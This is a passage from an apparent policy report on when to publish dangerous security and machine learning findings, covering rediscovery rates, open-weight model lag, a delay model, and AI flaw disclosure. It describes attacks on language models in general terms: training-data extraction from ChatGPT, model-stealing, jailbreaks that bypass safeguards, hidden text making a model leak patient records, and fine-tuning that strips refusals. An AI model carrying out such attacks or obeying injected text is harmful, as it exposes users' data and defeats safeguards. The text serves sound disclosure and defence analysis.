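| MIFARE Classic | 7 months | Extra checks at sensitive buildings | Cards, and often card readers |
| Megamos Crypto | 33 months | Better settings | The cipher |
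| Processors (Spectre and Meltdown) | 7 months | Software defences, though some developers were not ready | The processors |

Researchers waited about as long to publish the flaws in MIFARE Classic as they did to publish the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, but the delay achieved more for Spectre and Meltdown. A few companies and groups of developers write the operating systems that most computers use, so their fixes protected a large number of people. No equivalent group could strengthen the world's door passes. This difference in how hard a defence is to spread, which Shevlane and Dafoe describe, mattered more than the length of the delay.

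The extra two years that the English court imposed on the Megamos paper seem to have done little except delay publication. The measures that Verdult and colleagues describe concerned settings, and in 2015 the researchers still had to urge the industry to adopt better ciphers. If cars last 15 years and their ages are evenly spread, only about 13% of the affected cars would have left the road in two years, even if every new car had a better chip. The ban may have stopped some thieves who could have used the paper but not the commercial tool. But owners and independent experts waited two more years for details that would have helped them judge the risk.

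A delay can therefore be worthwhile without a complete fix, but only if someone has a plan for using it. For example, the Dutch government's door checks reduced the harm within days and did not depend on NXP. Silvanovich now encourages all vendors to prepare ways of protecting users without a patch, since attackers may find a flaw first. A researcher who asks for a delay, or a company that demands one, should be able to name the people who will use it and say what they can finish in that time.

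Supporters of openness would object that this gives too much credit to the delays and too little to publication. Blaze and Schneier argue that owners keep buying weak systems as long as the weaknesses stay secret. British transport provides good evidence for this, since the order to withdraw the MIFARE Classic came only after the Dutch research had embarrassed its users. Lock makers, by contrast, warned no one during decades of secrecy.

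Openness worked best where one organisation owned the whole system and bought the replacements. London's transport authority could choose a stronger card for millions of passengers. The owner of a block of flats could read about the lock flaw and do nothing, and the tenants would bear most of the risk. Publicising a flaw does not guarantee replacement, and MIFARE Classic is still in use even though better cards have been on sale for years.

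It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from the published details. The Dutch government acted on a private warning and a demonstration, months before the paper came out. ITSO gave its order after the full paper came out, but it had known about the problem since at least the public warning in March and may have needed time to agree a plan. If a convincing demonstration is enough to make owners act, researchers can apply pressure without publishing the details.

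A researcher could show a bank that a cloned voice gets past its telephone security. If the bank does nothing, the researcher could announce publicly that its checks are weak. The bank can replace those checks, and people can see why it should without having the model's weights. Publicity is less useful for protecting a grandmother who trusts a familiar voice, because no organisation can be embarrassed into replacing that trust with something safer.

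## How soon others will have the result

Delaying publication stops protecting people once attackers have the result, so anyone choosing a publication date needs to estimate how soon others will rediscover it. The best measurements of rediscovery are for software flaws and, more recently, AI models.

### Software flaws before AI

Software makers sometimes receive two reports of the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used these duplicates to estimate how often rediscovery happens. It covered more than 2,600 flaws, mostly serious ones, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. The rediscovery rate was the percentage of recorded flaws that two different parties had reported.

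The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 2 of the 57 OpenSSL flaws were rediscovered. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of RAND reported a much lower figure. They had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits for *zero-day* vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public patch. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the share was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

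Exploits in the collection lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted a long or short life. Someone keeping a flaw secret therefore couldn't tell whether it would stay secret for one year or ten.

The two studies differ more over short periods than in their yearly rates. Herr and colleagues' figures imply that a second party found over 6% of Chrome flaws within a month, whereas RAND's figure is under 1% in three months. Much of the difference probably comes from who was looking. Many people search popular browsers for flaws, often with similar tools, and some earn rewards for their reports. Herr and colleagues also counted cases in which an outsider and Google's automatic testing found the same flaw. The exploits RAND studied were meant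 for secret use, so their owners had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss.

Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet, so both may understate how many attackers knew. The concentration of rediscoveries in the first month is also partly a result of the method. Hardly anyone reports a flaw again once a patch is public, so the records miss people who would have found it later.

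Herr and colleagues had to correct the first version of their paper, from July 2017, because it counted some duplicates that Google's testing software generated automatically or that one person filed twice. The correction slightly lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox. Herr and colleagues also removed a thought experiment about flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret. In it, they had suggested that rediscovery of flaws known to the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-day flaws detected in use each year.

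As far as anyone could tell, most flaws stayed private for longer than a 90-day embargo by either measure. So in 2017, slow vendors were a better reason for a deadline than the risk of rediscovery.

### How AI has changed the rate

The people who shortened their disclosure deadlines in November 2026 think independent rediscovery has become more likely. Anthropic wrote that older policies, including its own, had assumed rediscovery was unlikely, but that the company was seeing more of it as models improved. Silvanovich thinks a flaw reported today poses a much higher immediate risk than one reported a year ago did.

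Neither organisation gives a rate, so we can't tell from their accounts whether rediscovery has doubled or risen tenfold. The accounts still deserve some weight, because both organisations handle many reports and would notice an increase in duplicates. Someone could measure the change by repeating the 2017 count on this year's records, since the makers of Chrome and Firefox still log duplicate reports.

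There is good reason to expect independent rediscovery to become more common. Herr and colleagues pointed out that when a tool for finding flaws is widely available, attackers are more likely to use it too. They were referring to *fuzzers*, programs that feed junk data to other software until it crashes. Language models are a more capable tool of the same kind, and two people who use the same model to examine the same code may well find the same flaw. Calif and Wiz independently found the same PHP flaw in 2026, which fits this pattern, though one case is not enough to establish a rate.

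Attackers also need less time to turn a known flaw into a working attack. In RAND's collection, developers typically took 22 days to build an exploit after finding a usable flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the code but not yet sent to users to build working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This was not independent rediscovery, because the model could work from the fixes, but it can end an embargo just as effectively.

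### How long it takes to match a model

Rediscovering a model means training another one that can do the same things. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and two Brown students publicly released their replication, OpenGPT-2, about six months later, in late August.

Capable groups had the result sooner. Besides the private replications, OpenAI's timeline for August lists a version by Nvidia researchers with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the model OpenAI was withholding. The six months is therefore a fair estimate of how long an ordinary spammer had to wait, but it greatly overstates the wait for a well-funded laboratory.

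Researchers now regularly estimate how soon others will match restricted language models by comparing those models with *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The estimates differ by several months.

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of general ability, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best restricted ones by an average of four months since January 2026. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests on one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

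AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the most detail on hacking ability. AISI set the models 70 short security tasks, from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need an expert. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On the long attack, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

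| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
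| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's two general estimates are averages over a period, while most of the others describe particular models. Estimates also depend on the choice of tests. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking but six months behind in general ability.

The lag can also be defined in more than one way. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model first reaching it. One such gap for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was about ten months, although the model was not that far behind the best closed model at the time. This definition suits a decision about timing fairly well because it measures how long a given ability stayed out of public hands.

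AISI found that open models had narrowed the gap in hacking ability, which had been 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It warned that this could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, soon came close to matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building exploits. It announced GLM-5.3 in August and at first limited access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By early September it had published the weights. Anthropic's researchers then tested the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that it was strong at building complete exploits without human help, the skill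 that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

A downloadable model of similar skill appeared about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and one arrived about three months later. GLM-5.3 also had weak safeguards, which simple techniques bypassed between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on the safeguarded Claude models.

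Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that an open rival is dangerous. But Epoch AI's estimate supports the main finding, and Z.ai's caution in August suggests that it saw some risk too. The lag varies by skill. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but trailed both at developing exploits.

Other open-weight developers were further behind. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July, did significantly worse than the newest restricted models. This lag does little to protect defenders, since attackers need only one good model.

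How much harm followed is much less certain. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

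### The adaptation buffer

Defenders can prepare in the months before a dangerous ability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when that ability is widely available.

Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper, and Toner's argument depends on both trends. A government can find out who is building the most advanced systems by watching a few enormous computing centres. But to stop anyone from having a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people, because the computing power required keeps falling.

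Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An attempt to restrict AI abilities forever would similarly become more intrusive and less effective over time.

Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware took a year or less to match what the best models could do. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. One long run of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get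 as far.

Toner argues that the danger remains even if restriction cannot last, and so disagrees with some supporters of open models, who conclude that there is no point in restricting anything. Toner would use the buffer before dangerous capabilities spread to help power and water companies improve their computer security, build defensive tools with the best models, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Toner's suggestions for biology include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner, who is not an expert in either field, offers these as examples of the scale of effort required.

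One of the two ways to lengthen the buffer is to delay the spread of the ability, for example by keeping new models private for some months. The other is to predict the ability earlier, so that preparation can start before anyone has built it. Suppose a bank learns in January that convincing voice cloning will probably exist by summer and be free by Christmas. It has nearly a year to replace its voice passwords, about twice as long as if it had waited for the first demonstration.

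Some people think defenders need no buffer, because they can always use a newer model than the attackers have. Toner accepts that this may work to some extent, but it works badly where the obstacle isn't a lack of intelligence. A better model can write a patch for a hospital's software, but somebody still has to switch off the old system and install the new one.

The buffer may also be too short. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving almost no time to prepare. Even a longer buffer helps little if too few people can use it, as the backlog of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing showed.

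*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more generally that adaptation should complement attempts to control what AI systems can do. It calls a society's capacity to adapt *resilience*. Two countries with the same five months of warning could have very different protection if one has engineers ready to act and the other has to recruit them first.

### A simple model of the best delay

A small calculation shows how rediscovery and adaptation affect the best publication date. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

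Suppose a laboratory has a result that no patch can make safe. The calculation uses three quantities:

- *h* is the harm attackers do each month once they have the result.
- *c* is the monthly cost of withholding it, such as research and defensive work that other people cannot do.
- *r* is the monthly rate of rediscovery. If attackers would take 12 months on average to get the result by themselves, *r* is 1/12.

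The laboratory cannot see whether attackers have already found the result. If they find it at a constant rate of *r* per month, the chance that they still lack it after *T* months is e^(−*rT*). With *r* at 1/12, this chance is 37% after one year and 14% after two.

Each extra month of waiting causes a loss *c*, whatever the attackers know. It prevents harm *h* only if they still lack the result, so the expected harm prevented is *h* multiplied by the probability that they lack it, or *h*e^(−*rT*).

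At the start this is simply *h*. If *h* is smaller than *c*, even the first month of waiting costs more than it saves, and the laboratory should publish at once. If *h* is larger, waiting is worthwhile at first, but the benefit shrinks as rediscovery becomes more likely. The best time to publish is when the benefit has fallen to equal the cost:

*h*e^(−*rT*) = *c*

Dividing both sides by *h* and taking natural logarithms gives −*rT* = ln(*c*/*h*), which rearranges to:

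*T* = ln(*h*/*c*) / *r*

If the harm is three times the cost, the best delay is ln 3, or about 1.10, times the average time to rediscovery. That is 13.2 months if rediscovery takes 12 months on average, and 3.3 months if it takes 3. A developer who expected rediscovery to take six months, roughly the lag that Epoch AI estimated for GLM-5.3, would wait 6.6 months.

In each case the laboratory publishes when the chance that attackers still lack the result falls to one in three, because waiting then prevents a third of *h*, which equals *c*.

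Adaptation can be added by supposing that the laboratory issues a public warning at the start and that society's defences then improve steadily. If the harm attackers can do shrinks at a monthly rate *a*, it falls from *h* to *h*e^(−*aT*) after *T* months. An extra month of waiting now prevents *h*e^(−*aT*) multiplied by e^(−*rT*), which is *h*e^(−(*r*+*a*)*T*). Setting this equal to *c* as before gives:

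*T* = ln(*h*/*c*) / (*r* + *a*)

With *a* at 1/24, the harm halves about every 17 months. If *r* is 1/12, the two rates add up to 1/8, and the best delay falls from 13.2 months to 8.8.

| Harm divided by cost (*h*/*c*) | Average time to rediscovery | Adaptation rate (*a*) | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | None | 13.2 months |
| 3 | 3 months | None | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 1/24 | 8.8 months |
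| 1,000 | 12 months | None | 83 months |
| 1,000 | 12 months | 1/24 | 55 months |

A delay is meant to give people time to adapt, and as they adapt, the delay needed becomes shorter. Once defences have improved, publication does less damage, so there is less reason to keep the details secret. The laboratory can therefore publish the details earlier if it gives the warning first. If it withholds the warning too, it bears the drawbacks of delay without prompting anyone to adapt.

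The delay depends more on the speed of rediscovery than on the size of the harm. Making rediscovery four times as fast cuts the delay to a quarter. Raising the harm more than 300-fold, from 3 times the cost to 1,000 times, lengthens the delay only about sixfold. A developer with a week for research before choosing a date would often do better to find out how far behind its rivals are than to refine its estimate of the harm.

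Fast rediscovery also makes the choice of date matter less. In the first example, waiting 13.2 months prevents harm worth 24 months of *c*, for a net gain of 10.8. If rediscovery takes only 3 months on average, the best date gains only 2.7. The exact date isn't critical in the first example either, since publishing after six months would still gain 8.2.

### Where the model fails

Usually nobody knows *h*. OpenAI guessed at the harm GPT-2 might do and saw almost none during the release. The logarithm makes large errors in *h* less serious for very dangerous results, but a small error can matter a great deal when *h* is close to *c*. If *h* is 1.5 times *c* and rediscovery takes a year, the best delay is about five months. If *h* is slightly less than *c*, the laboratory should not wait.

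Rediscovery also becomes more likely each month as computing gets cheaper and AI speeds up research, so assuming a constant *r* can make the delay too long. A constant rate is doubtful for AI models also because training takes time, and a rival six months behind will probably not catch up next week. If the laboratory is confident of that gap, it should withhold the model for about six months and then reconsider. It can still use the rule of publishing when the chance that attackers lack the result falls to *c*/*h*, but it has to estimate that chance directly.

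Sometimes the laboratory can see rediscovery happen, such as when a rival publishes the weights of an equivalent model. It then doesn't need to guess a date in advance, and can wait to publish until the rival's release or until defences are good enough, whichever comes first. This doesn't work for a software flaw, because a criminal who finds it will not announce it.

The warning may itself speed up rediscovery. The programmer quoted by Schneier, for example, had AI agents that found a flaw from little more than a rumour. Suppose the laboratory never publishes the details, and *r* is 1/12 without a warning. Over the first year, attackers would do harm worth 4.4 months of *h* on average. A warning that starts adaptation at a rate of 1/24 lowers this to 3.2, but if it also doubles the rate of rediscovery, the figure rises to 5.0. Over two years, even the warning that doubles rediscovery reduces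 the harm, from 13.6 months of *h* to 10.4. An early warning is therefore safest when it reveals little about the method, and more useful when people have time to act on it.

*r* should describe how soon the people likely to do the harm will have the result. This may be much later than the first replication, because a group that replicates a result may keep it private.

The calculation is least reliable for catastrophes. If the harm is 1,000 times the cost, it gives a publication date of 83 months, by which time there is only a one in 1,000 chance that attackers still lack the result. But if rediscovery takes 24 months on average instead of 12, the chance at that point is about 3%, and another month of secrecy would still be worth about 32 times its cost. A laboratory that made this mistake with many small results could learn from the early ones. It might get no second chance after publishing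 the recipe for a pandemic virus, so an average over many imagined attempts is a poor guide to that decision.

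## Which timing rule suits which machine learning result

Machine learning produces several different kinds of dangerous result. A researcher may find that a chatbot leaks private data, or that a program for designing medicines can also design poisons. A company may train a model that would be dangerous if misused. The most useful question about each is who could reduce the harm.

### A flaw in one company's service

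If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can change it for everyone at once. Users have nothing to install, so there is no patch gap. Warning the developer privately and publishing after a deadline therefore suits a flaw in such a model at least as well as it suits a flaw in ordinary software.

On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed ChatGPT behaving oddly. On 31 July his team worked out that the chatbot was reproducing passages from its training data word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports recovering more than ten thousand examples for about $200. The output often included real contact details, according to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. The team told OpenAI on 30 August, waited 90 days and published on 28 November.

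By then OpenAI had blocked the exploit, as 404 Media found when it tried the attack for *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. But a reporter for The Decoder still got random text from a copy of the model on Microsoft's cloud service, though he could not tell whether it was training data. A hosted model can therefore have a patch gap if more than one company hosts it, so researchers should find out which companies do before they set a deadline.

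The flaw nearly became public before Nasr's team told OpenAI about it. In the first days of August, other researchers noticed the same odd behaviour and one posted about it online, but they did not realise where the text came from. Nasr's team sent OpenAI its draft 30 days after recognising the flaw. A short message on 31 July would have been better.

In its post, the team distinguishes between blocking an exploit and fixing the vulnerability behind it. OpenAI could easily make ChatGPT refuse one kind of request, but the model still contained the memorised text, and a different request might extract it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later reported two new attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from popular commercial models. Ninety days was long enough to block the exploit, but even a much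 longer embargo would probably not have removed the vulnerability. The team was right to publish anyway, because people building products around private data needed to know that these models memorise it.

A 90-day deadline also worked for a flaw that let outsiders copy part of a commercial model through its public service. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They asked OpenAI's permission first and deleted the data afterwards. According to their blog post of the same name (2024), they warned the affected companies in December 2023, and also warned several companies that were not vulnerable in case a variant worked on them. Google changed its service after the 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers published later that month. The changes made the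 attack much more expensive but not impossible.

The researchers could not safely have waited much longer, because another group had found the same flaw independently. At OpenAI's request, they left out the internal dimensions of models that were still in use and printed only those of older models. The fix made the method safer to publish, but it did not make the dimensions any less confidential. Researchers therefore need to decide separately whether to publish a flaw and whether to publish the information they obtained through it.

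Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, which must have helped them be taken seriously. Others have had more difficulty. In May 2026 a researcher named Green reported a weakness in how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google protect their models' private reasoning, but by Green's account the companies did not accept that it mattered for security. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues then showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) that a broader form of the weakness could expose users' passwords, and they sent the companies full details. By August their attacks no longer worked.

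Companies have also been slow to say which reports they want. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, notes that academics published the first attack that copies a model in 2016. No vendor in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for newer problems with language models.

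Ninety days now looks generous for a hosted model. Anthropic will soon give other software makers 30 days for serious flaws, and it would have little reason to object to the same deadline, since it can update its own service without relying on others.

### A weakness that many models share

A jailbreak that gets around one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too. The companies may have trained their models on similar data or built them in similar ways, as Ruth Appel of Stanford University explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). A researcher who warns only one company leaves other companies' customers exposed.

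In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Shayne Longpre of MIT called the way AI flaws are reported "a little bit of the Wild West". Some people post jailbreaks on social media, others tell a single company, and some tell nobody because they fear the consequences. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors. Researchers would fill in a standard report, and companies would promise not to sue those who had followed the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could act on it, including model developers, the websites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would hear later, and for sensitive flaws the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it.

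The standard report would include how often a flaw produces a bad answer, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. Suppose a fix reduces a jailbreak's success rate from 50% to 2%. The company may consider the problem solved, but someone who can make 100 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers and companies could argue for months about whether such a flaw is fixed, so the publication date should not depend on their agreement.

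When a jailbreak affects several companies' models, the researcher should warn them all on the same day and give them the same deadline, rather than wait for every company to block it. If six companies each have an 80% chance of blocking the jailbreak within 90 days, independently of one another, the chance that all six do so is only about 26%. A researcher who waits for all of them can't publish until the slowest has finished.

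Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that informing a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more of filling in forms. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and then built their own, with advice from 49 experts. Their system uses one form with six compulsory questions and suggests recipients. At its launch in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

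A better form will not help if companies refuse the reports. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work and do not suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

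OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons, but researchers must first sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, and neither company's terms make clear whether a researcher may warn a second developer. These agreements remove the threat of publication, a fault Schneier found in similar agreements for software. Anthropic has looser rules for jailbreaks that get hacking help from its Fable 5 model. Anyone can report one without signing anything, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government had just forced Anthropic to suspend the model.

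They want agreements to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, while the full prompts and the harmful answers stay confidential. This division is sensible. Project Zero can defend publishing sample code partly because using it in an attack usually takes skill, but anyone who can type can use a jailbreak. When the deadline passes, the researcher should name the affected models and say which companies have acted, but withhold any prompt that still works.

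Other researchers can still check the work if a few of them see the details withheld from the public. The public version of *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, includes cleaned-up prompts and measurements but leaves out the riskiest details. Affected companies and peer reviewers could get the full transcripts in confidence, along with a *cryptographic commitment*, a digital fingerprint that shows whether anyone has since altered the withheld files.

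An embargo on a jailbreak should be short, because other people can find jailbreaks too. Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, combined simple public techniques and found at least tens of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested, so blocking one leaves many others. A disclosure deadline can still get a company to block the easiest ones, and it gives the public a record of how quickly each company responds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse publish these response times.

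### Weights that people have already downloaded

Nasr's team also extracted training data from models with published weights, and sent early drafts to the developers of several of these models. The developers could change how they trained the next version, but they could not remove memorised text from copies on other people's computers.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, the people to warn are its developer and the companies that host it or have built products on it. Suppose a hospital uses a downloaded model to summarise letters, and a researcher finds that hidden text in a letter can make the model reveal other patients' records. The hospital cannot repair the model, but it can stop giving the model access to more than one patient's records at a time. A few weeks' notice gives the larger users time to make such changes. After that the researcher has to publish the warning, because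 nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded the weights.

Delaying disclosure achieves much less if the flaw only lets people misuse their own copy of a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave one of OpenAI's models extra training that removed almost all its refusals of unsafe requests and left it otherwise about as capable as before. Other models were already circulating in versions without safeguards. Someone who can get such a version has little need for a jailbreak, so keeping a jailbreak secret protects people mainly if it also works on hosted models.

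### A demonstration of misuse

In 2022, researchers showed that a program for designing drugs could search for poisons just as easily. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer research, reports that the program produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers synthesized none of the molecules. They published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

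No company could patch this, because the program's ability to predict toxicity makes it useful for designing safe drugs. The closest equivalents to defenders are sellers of the chemicals or equipment a poisoner would need, followed by companies that control access to drug-design programs. The Paraphrase Project's researchers could approach a small group of DNA companies, but a computer-designed poison may have many possible ingredients, sold by many suppliers.

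The warning itself revealed a lot. A skilled chemist with a similar program could probably have repeated the work after reading a summary, so withholding the details mainly hindered people without that skill. But the idea was also fairly obvious, and drug designers who hadn't considered it needed to know about it before they shared their own programs. Publishing the warning was therefore reasonable, ideally after giving the authorities that control chemical weapons a few weeks' private notice.

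The list of molecules is a much easier decision. Hardly anyone has a good use for tens of thousands of predicted poisons, so withholding the list does little harm, and the simple model of delay implies a very long wait. People who build screening tools may need part of the list, which they could get through vetted access. Ovadya and Whittlestone's periodic evaluation suits the rest. Every year or two, someone could check whether suppliers would recognise the molecules, and if they never do, the list can stay private.

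The toxicity of the new molecules is still only a prediction. The type H case showed why someone should check an alarming claim, but making new nerve agents to test their toxicity would be a poor way to check this one. The warning doesn't depend on any particular molecule, because its main point is that the program was easy to redirect. A trusted laboratory can confirm that on a computer.

### Publishing a model's weights

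OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and published it in August. The company tried to find out before release what the most capable attackers could do with the finished model, whereas with GPT-2 it had released smaller versions first and watched how people used them.

Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, call their method *malicious fine-tuning*. They played the part of an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They first trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

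OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, its own model whose weights were private. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, the two were about equal on average. Extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, where it did no better than o3. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

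The comparison with other open-weight models was less reassuring. The modified gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, and clearly the best on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. But Wallace and colleagues had not given the rival models the same training, so the comparison probably overstated its lead. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology with open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

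This gave OpenAI a better basis for a decision than it had in 2019. A bad test result before release delays the developer somewhat, whereas evidence of misuse after release comes too late. The tests also used the actual model instead of a weaker version. And OpenAI had defined its risk level in advance, so outsiders could at least see what standard it claimed to apply.

The tests still had weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the biology tests substituted harmless questions for dangerous ones, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points. OpenAI chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision itself. A favourable result would be easier to believe if an outside body had the power to delay the release.

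Attackers will also keep finding better ways to train and use a model for as long as copies exist, so it should pass by a comfortable margin. It is hard to tell how large that margin was for gpt-oss. OpenAI was already treating another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up if developers compare each model only with those already available, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, a developer that looked only at the added risk could publish another model just as good at building exploits, and then a slightly better one. A fixed limit prevents this, although it becomes harder to defend once a rival has passed it.

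Testing measures what a model can do, but not how many people will try to misuse it or how quickly everyone else will adapt. A developer can learn some of this by offering the model as a hosted service for a few months before publishing the weights.

Defenders could use the same months. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which applies game theory to release decisions, points out that publication gives attackers and defenders the new model at the same time, while an embargo leaves both with the old one. Neither option gives defenders a lead. Letting them use the model first could, and Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview. Because rivals are only months behind, this early access should have an end date, and the developer should then release the weights only if the model has passed its tests.

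### Publication rules written for machine learning

In 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed that machine learning borrow institutions from older fields. Biologists assign microbes to safety levels, each with its own precautions. Machine learning could similarly have risk levels, outside experts to judge which level applies, and a body to coordinate releases. A shared vetting system would spare researchers from searching the internet for clues about each person who asks for a model. They did not recommend a particular timing rule, and they described several ways any rule could fail. Two papers that are harmless on their own may be dangerous in combination, or a field may advance so gradually that no single paper seems worth delaying.

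The Partnership on AI's 2021 recommendations on responsible publication focused more on habits than on dates. The Partnership asked laboratories to consider possible harms early in a project and conferences to review papers for them. Early review gives researchers time to find someone who can defend against those harms before the paper is ready. But the recommendations don't specify when a researcher who has decided to delay publication should stop waiting.

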